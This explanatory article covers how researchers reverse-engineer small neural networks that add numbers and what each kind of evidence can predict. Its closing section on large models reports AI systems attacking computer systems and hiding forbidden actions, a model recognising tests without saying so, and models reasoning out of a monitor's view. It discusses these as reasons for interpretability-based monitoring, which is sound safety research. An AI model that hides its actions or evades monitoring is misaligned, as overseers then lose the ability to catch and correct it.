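| MIPS adder | One pair of bits at a time | Aligned bits | Ripple-carry | Proof of the extracted program for ten columns | None reported |
| Papazov and colleagues' adder | Both numbers on an unlimited grid | Every visible step of worked sums | Schoolbook addition | Proof of the extracted machine for every length | Some runs failed on repeated digits |

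Only the last two networks have proofs, and these apply to the program or machine that researchers extracted. Both networks also had a lot of help from their input layout or training data. The Neural GPU had less help, and nobody has worked out how it adds. This difference doesn't prove that help makes a network readable, since researchers who want a proof also tend to choose networks they expect to understand.

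### What hides the procedure

Many settings of the weights give the same behaviour. The MIPS adder, for example, could have stored its two hidden numbers in infinitely many mixtures without changing any answer. One piece of information can also occupy many units, as the carries did in the recurrent network that PLOT examined. Primozic's adder has continuous values where a program would have symbols, so one of its units can receive a total of 2.19. GPT-J may combine several approximate procedures, since fitted waves preserved only about three quarters of its performance.

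Sometimes a procedure is hard to recognize because the observer expects a different one. Someone looking for carries in the 1986 adder could easily miss that one hidden unit was on when the sum was less than 4.

Better analysis can overcome mixing, spreading and wrong expectations, because in those cases the network may contain an exact procedure in a form that is hard to read. MIPS used simpler coordinates for the hidden state, and PLOT found the carries more reliably when it searched combinations of hidden numbers. In the 1986 adder, sorting the inputs by their sum is enough to reveal the procedure.

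Continuous values are harder to deal with. Primozic's network can be described fairly briefly as a weighted sum followed by waves, but getting the right bits also depends on each total being on the correct side of zero, and in one case the margin is only 0.003. A symbolic program would omit these margins, although they determine how much error in the weights the network can tolerate.

If a network combines approximate procedures, there may be no short program that matches it exactly. One of Zhechev and Walas's adders, for example, gives the same answers as ripple-carry addition on 65,529 of the 65,536 input pairs, so "ripple-carry addition" plus a list of the seven exceptions would describe its answers exactly. If a 32-bit adder had the same share of errors, the list would need about two quadrillion entries. An exact description could be much shorter only if the errors followed some pattern.

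### Several explanations for one network

Even a successful analysis may find more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could list possible explanations systematically. Their main example is a network that computes XOR, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output.

They explained it in two ways. One was to find a circuit, a part of the network that still computes XOR when everything else is removed, and then work out which logic gate each of its units could represent. They found 85 circuits that got every answer right. Each allowed about 536 consistent assignments of logic gates on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

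The other way was to start with an algorithm and look for its intermediate values in the network, as PLOT did with the carries. Even XOR has several algorithms. One checks that at least one input is on but not both, and another checks whether a is on without b or b without a. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms, and with both, whenever they swapped internal values, the output changed as the algorithm predicted. The two algorithms matched the network in a total of 159 ways.

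Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit explanation, and choosing the simplest explanation did not resolve the ambiguity. The team also trained a network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

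These counts may exaggerate the problem for adders. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a hidden unit takes only about four values, and many logic gates fit those values. An 8-bit adder has 65,536 inputs, so a wrong explanation could fail on many more of them. Méloux and colleagues also found fewer explanations when one network had to compute several functions at once, though the decline levelled off after four functions.

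*Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) found much more similarity between networks that do decimal arithmetic. Of 46 small transformers tested on tasks with up to 13 digits, 29 got more than 99.99% of answers right. All the accurate ones used the same basic algorithm, which works from the highest digit down and gradually determines which columns will receive a carry. But the networks differed in which attention heads did each part of the work, and when.

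The agreement makes it less likely that the researchers read an arbitrary pattern into one network. Other explanations remain possible, because the researchers confirmed the algorithm by patching on only four worked examples, and the XOR network passed such tests for two different algorithms.

According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025), a more basic problem is that common methods can produce plausible explanations even for untrained networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to social emotions in a dead salmon. The paper recommends testing each explanation against specific alternatives. Kantamneni and Tegmark did something like this when they compared their helix to a polynomial with the same number of terms.

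Whether having several explanations of a network is a problem depends on what they are used for. All the explanations of the XOR network give the same four answers, so any of them can be used to predict those answers. But they can lead to different predictions about the effect of removing a unit. Two explanations of an adder that match on every sum researchers have tested can also give different answers for other sums.

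### A network with 432 parameters

In *AlgZoo*, a collection of small networks, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) treats prediction as part of understanding. In ARC's view, explaining a network means estimating how well it performs by reasoning from its structure instead of running it on samples. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and do simple tasks. ARC spent the most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

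The smallest of these networks reads two numbers and has ten parameters. It has to pick the smaller number, since that is the second-largest of two. ARC built an ideal version by hand with weights of 1 and −1. After this version reads both numbers, one hidden unit contains the amount by which the second exceeds the first, and the other contains the amount by which the first exceeds the second. Either unit contains zero if there is no such excess. The network computes its output directly from these two values.

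The trained network is very similar, but for some inputs two coefficients that should be equal differ by about one part in 2,000, so the network can choose wrongly when the numbers are almost the same. ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The analysis also predicted which inputs the network fails on.

ARC also measures how much an explanation leaves to coincidence. Each yes-or-no fact about the network that the explanation needs but can't derive adds one bit. For the ten-parameter network, the total is about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of weights, 4 for comparing coefficients, and 22 for the two near-equalities. ARC considers a network fully understood if this total is no larger than the amount of selection that training applied to it. Under this standard, a huge list of special cases would not qualify as an explanation, even if accurate.

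The next network ARC studied reads three numbers, has 32 parameters and is 98.5% accurate. ARC thinks it more or less understands this network. The one after that reads ten numbers, has 432 parameters and is 95.3% accurate. ARC did not manage to understand it, but did find the roles of five of its 16 hidden units. For example, one unit approximately stores the largest number before the latest one, and another stores how much the latest number raised that maximum.

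ARC used these units to work out a method that leaves out each position in the list in turn and finds the largest of the other numbers. Leaving out the largest number gives the second-largest. A hand-made network with 22 hidden units uses this method and gets 99% right. But most of the trained network's hidden units have no counterpart in the hand-made one, and most of the remaining 11 have dense connections that ARC couldn't simplify.

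A ReLU network applies a linear formula in each region of its input space, so ARC checked the ten-parameter network region by region. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps, which soon makes this approach impractical. Random sampling remains much easier. Testing the 432-parameter network on 10,000 random lists would measure its accuracy to within about 0.4 percentage points. ARC would regard it as a major breakthrough to match sampling by reasoning from the weights.

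Primozic's adder had 422 parameters, almost the same number as ARC's network, so size alone does not explain why only Primozic's was readable. Primozic's network learned its task perfectly, and many of its weights had been rounded by Primozic. ARC's network makes about one mistake in 21, so a correct program for the task can't fully describe it. ARC also applies a stricter standard, which is that an explanation should let someone calculate the network's accuracy from its weights. Nobody has done this with Primozic's explanation.

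### What each kind of evidence supports

| Evidence | What it lets one predict | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random test | The error rate on similar random inputs | Rare kinds of input |
| Structured test | Behaviour on the kind of input tested | Difficult inputs that nobody thought of |
| Exhaustive check | Every answer at that length | Longer inputs or longer runs |
| Extraction | Each step, including some of the mistakes | The network may drift away from the extracted machine |
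| Proof | Every answer within the proof's scope | The network may differ from the program in the proof |

If a network gets all of 10,000 random sums right, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 0.03%. At that rate, it could still be wrong on about 20 of the 65,536 possible pairs of 8-bit operands, or on about 5.5 million billion of the 1.8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of 32-bit operands. Testing every pair would find any errors, but at a billion sums a second this would take well under a second for 8 bits and nearly 600 years for 32 bits.

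The estimate also applies only to random numbers, and the numbers in real calculations are often not random. Computers usually store −1 as a row of ones, so a program that counts down by adding −1 to a small number produces a long carry at nearly every step. An adder that fails on one random sum in a million could fail constantly in such a program.

Zhechev and Walas's grids update their cells partly at random, so even after testing all 65,536 pairs, a second run could give different errors. For networks without this randomness, one run is enough if the hardware and the running time stay the same.

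An extracted machine can predict a network's mistakes because one can run it on any input and inspect each step. However, some extraction methods leave out the network's irregularities. MIPS, for example, treats small deviations as noise, so its program could give the right answer where the network gives a wrong one. Such a program is more useful for identifying what the network approximates than for predicting when the network will fail.

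*Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) avoids the need to extract a rule from a trained network. Its method learns a logic circuit first and then converts it into a network, so the two agree exactly on every string of bits. The circuit's rule can be read exactly, but it may still be wrong on inputs outside the training data. Further ordinary training of the network can break the exact match with the circuit.

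A proof can sometimes cover the trained network itself. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) describes a recurrent adder whose units make hard on-or-off decisions. The researchers used Lean, a computer proof system, to prove the adder correct for every length. During training, it received the correct carry after every column. They had no proof for a variant that received a correction only after the last column. The paper also cites a proof by the same researchers that a language model's arithmetic is exact at every length. Each step of that calculation depends on a limited view of the text, and there are only finitely many such views, so the researchers could check them all.

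These proofs require a network whose steps fall into a finite number of cases, but they don't need the assumption that small errors stay small. Papazov and colleagues need that assumption to apply conclusions about their extracted machines to their networks.

Even an exact account of a network's procedure does not make all of its behavior predictable. Papazov and colleagues trained a controller with 4,335 parameters on 75 traces of five programs for a simple computer, with inputs of at most five symbols. The controller then ran ten programs, including five new ones, on inputs of up to 500 symbols, and the team proved that the machine extracted from it can run every program for that computer. Someone who knows this machine perfectly can predict its next step in any situation, but because of the halting problem, no general method can predict whether an arbitrary program running on it will ever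 stop.

### Predicting the mistakes

Knowing the task doesn't tell us which mistakes a network will make. The rule for addition predicts a network's output only when that output is correct. The correct answers are the same for all the networks in the opening table that add ordinary binary numbers, but those networks have different weaknesses.

Zhechev and Walas trained one network to do eight operations on 8-bit numbers. It got at least 98.6% of the result bits right in each operation, but when adding, it did no better than chance on the carry out of the highest column. A person who knew the formulas would expect this bit to be about as easy as the top bit of the result, since both depend on the same incoming carry. This was a single run, tested on 64 inputs per operation. The network had not finished learning, so a longer run might have corrected the fault.

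Knowing the mechanism can reveal such weaknesses in advance. Quirke and Barez could predict their transformer's failures on long carries because they knew how few columns it checks. ARC's analysis likewise pointed to failures on pairs of nearly equal numbers. Both explanations included the network's defect as well as the method it approximates.

A summary of a network's mechanism can account for 99.99% of its answers and still be useless for predicting the rest. For example, we know that the NCPU adders pass a carry from bit to bit, but we can't predict from this which seven sums one of them gets wrong. The errors presumably come from small differences in how the cells respond, which such summaries often leave out.

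### Large models

Most tasks people give a large language model have no complete rule for the right answer. Nothing like the two-state adder exists for giving advice or deciding whether an action is safe, so nobody can compare a procedure extracted from the model with the correct one, or prove that the two agree.

The adders show that networks can perform perfectly on inputs like their training data and fail on others. In He and Wu's experiments with short training inputs, all 72 networks fitted their training data. Of these, 21 had trained on inputs too short to contain every situation in their task, and none of the 21 generalized to longer ones. The best scored 71.5%. Researchers could detect such failures in arithmetic because they knew which sums are difficult and could calculate the answers. With a language model, they may not know which situations are difficult in the way that long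 carries are for adders.

But evidence from small adders may not carry over to large models. Most of the networks in the table learned a single task, and researchers often chose the smallest one that worked, which left little room for clear, separate parts. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most units in models with up to trillions of parameters are understandable. In InceptionV1, an older image network, almost none of the units in the last layer made sense. With newer architectural features but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them did. Cammarata blames the architecture and weak tools for the earlier confusion.

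Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, the spreading of information over many units may be less of an obstacle in large models, but the other obstacles above would remain. For example, the simple rules that Nikankin and colleagues found for single units do not amount to an exact procedure for arithmetic.

Many practical uses don't require a full explanation of the weights. To monitor a model, it may be enough to recognise certain internal states, just as we can find the carry in a recurrent network without explaining all its weights. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that turns a model's internal values into text. One copy of the model describes the values, and another tries to reconstruct them from the description. Training rewards both copies for accurate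 reconstruction.

Anthropic used the tool before it released Claude Opus 4.6. The descriptions indicated that the model sometimes treated a situation as a test without saying so in its output, and other methods supported the finding. But training does not directly reward the descriptions for being true. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 has the same weakness, and both need independent checks.

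Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on fully understanding how networks work by breaking them down into interpretable parts. It now concentrates on research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on less detailed descriptions of how models process information (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 3 December 2026). Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already moved away from full reverse-engineering (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025).

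Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and people need to find out why. Models are also getting better at reasoning without writing it out, so reading their output may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Complete explanations have also been hard to get, while work on tools that put internal activity into words has made more progress. But Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

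The change makes sense if the aim is to catch problems that have already left some trace in a model's internal state. It helps less with predicting how a model will behave in untested situations. A monitor that reads an adder's carry can compare it with the correct carry and report an error immediately, but it can't predict whether the next sum will be right. With a large model, there is often no correct value to compare with, so someone has to judge whether the state the monitor reports is a problem.
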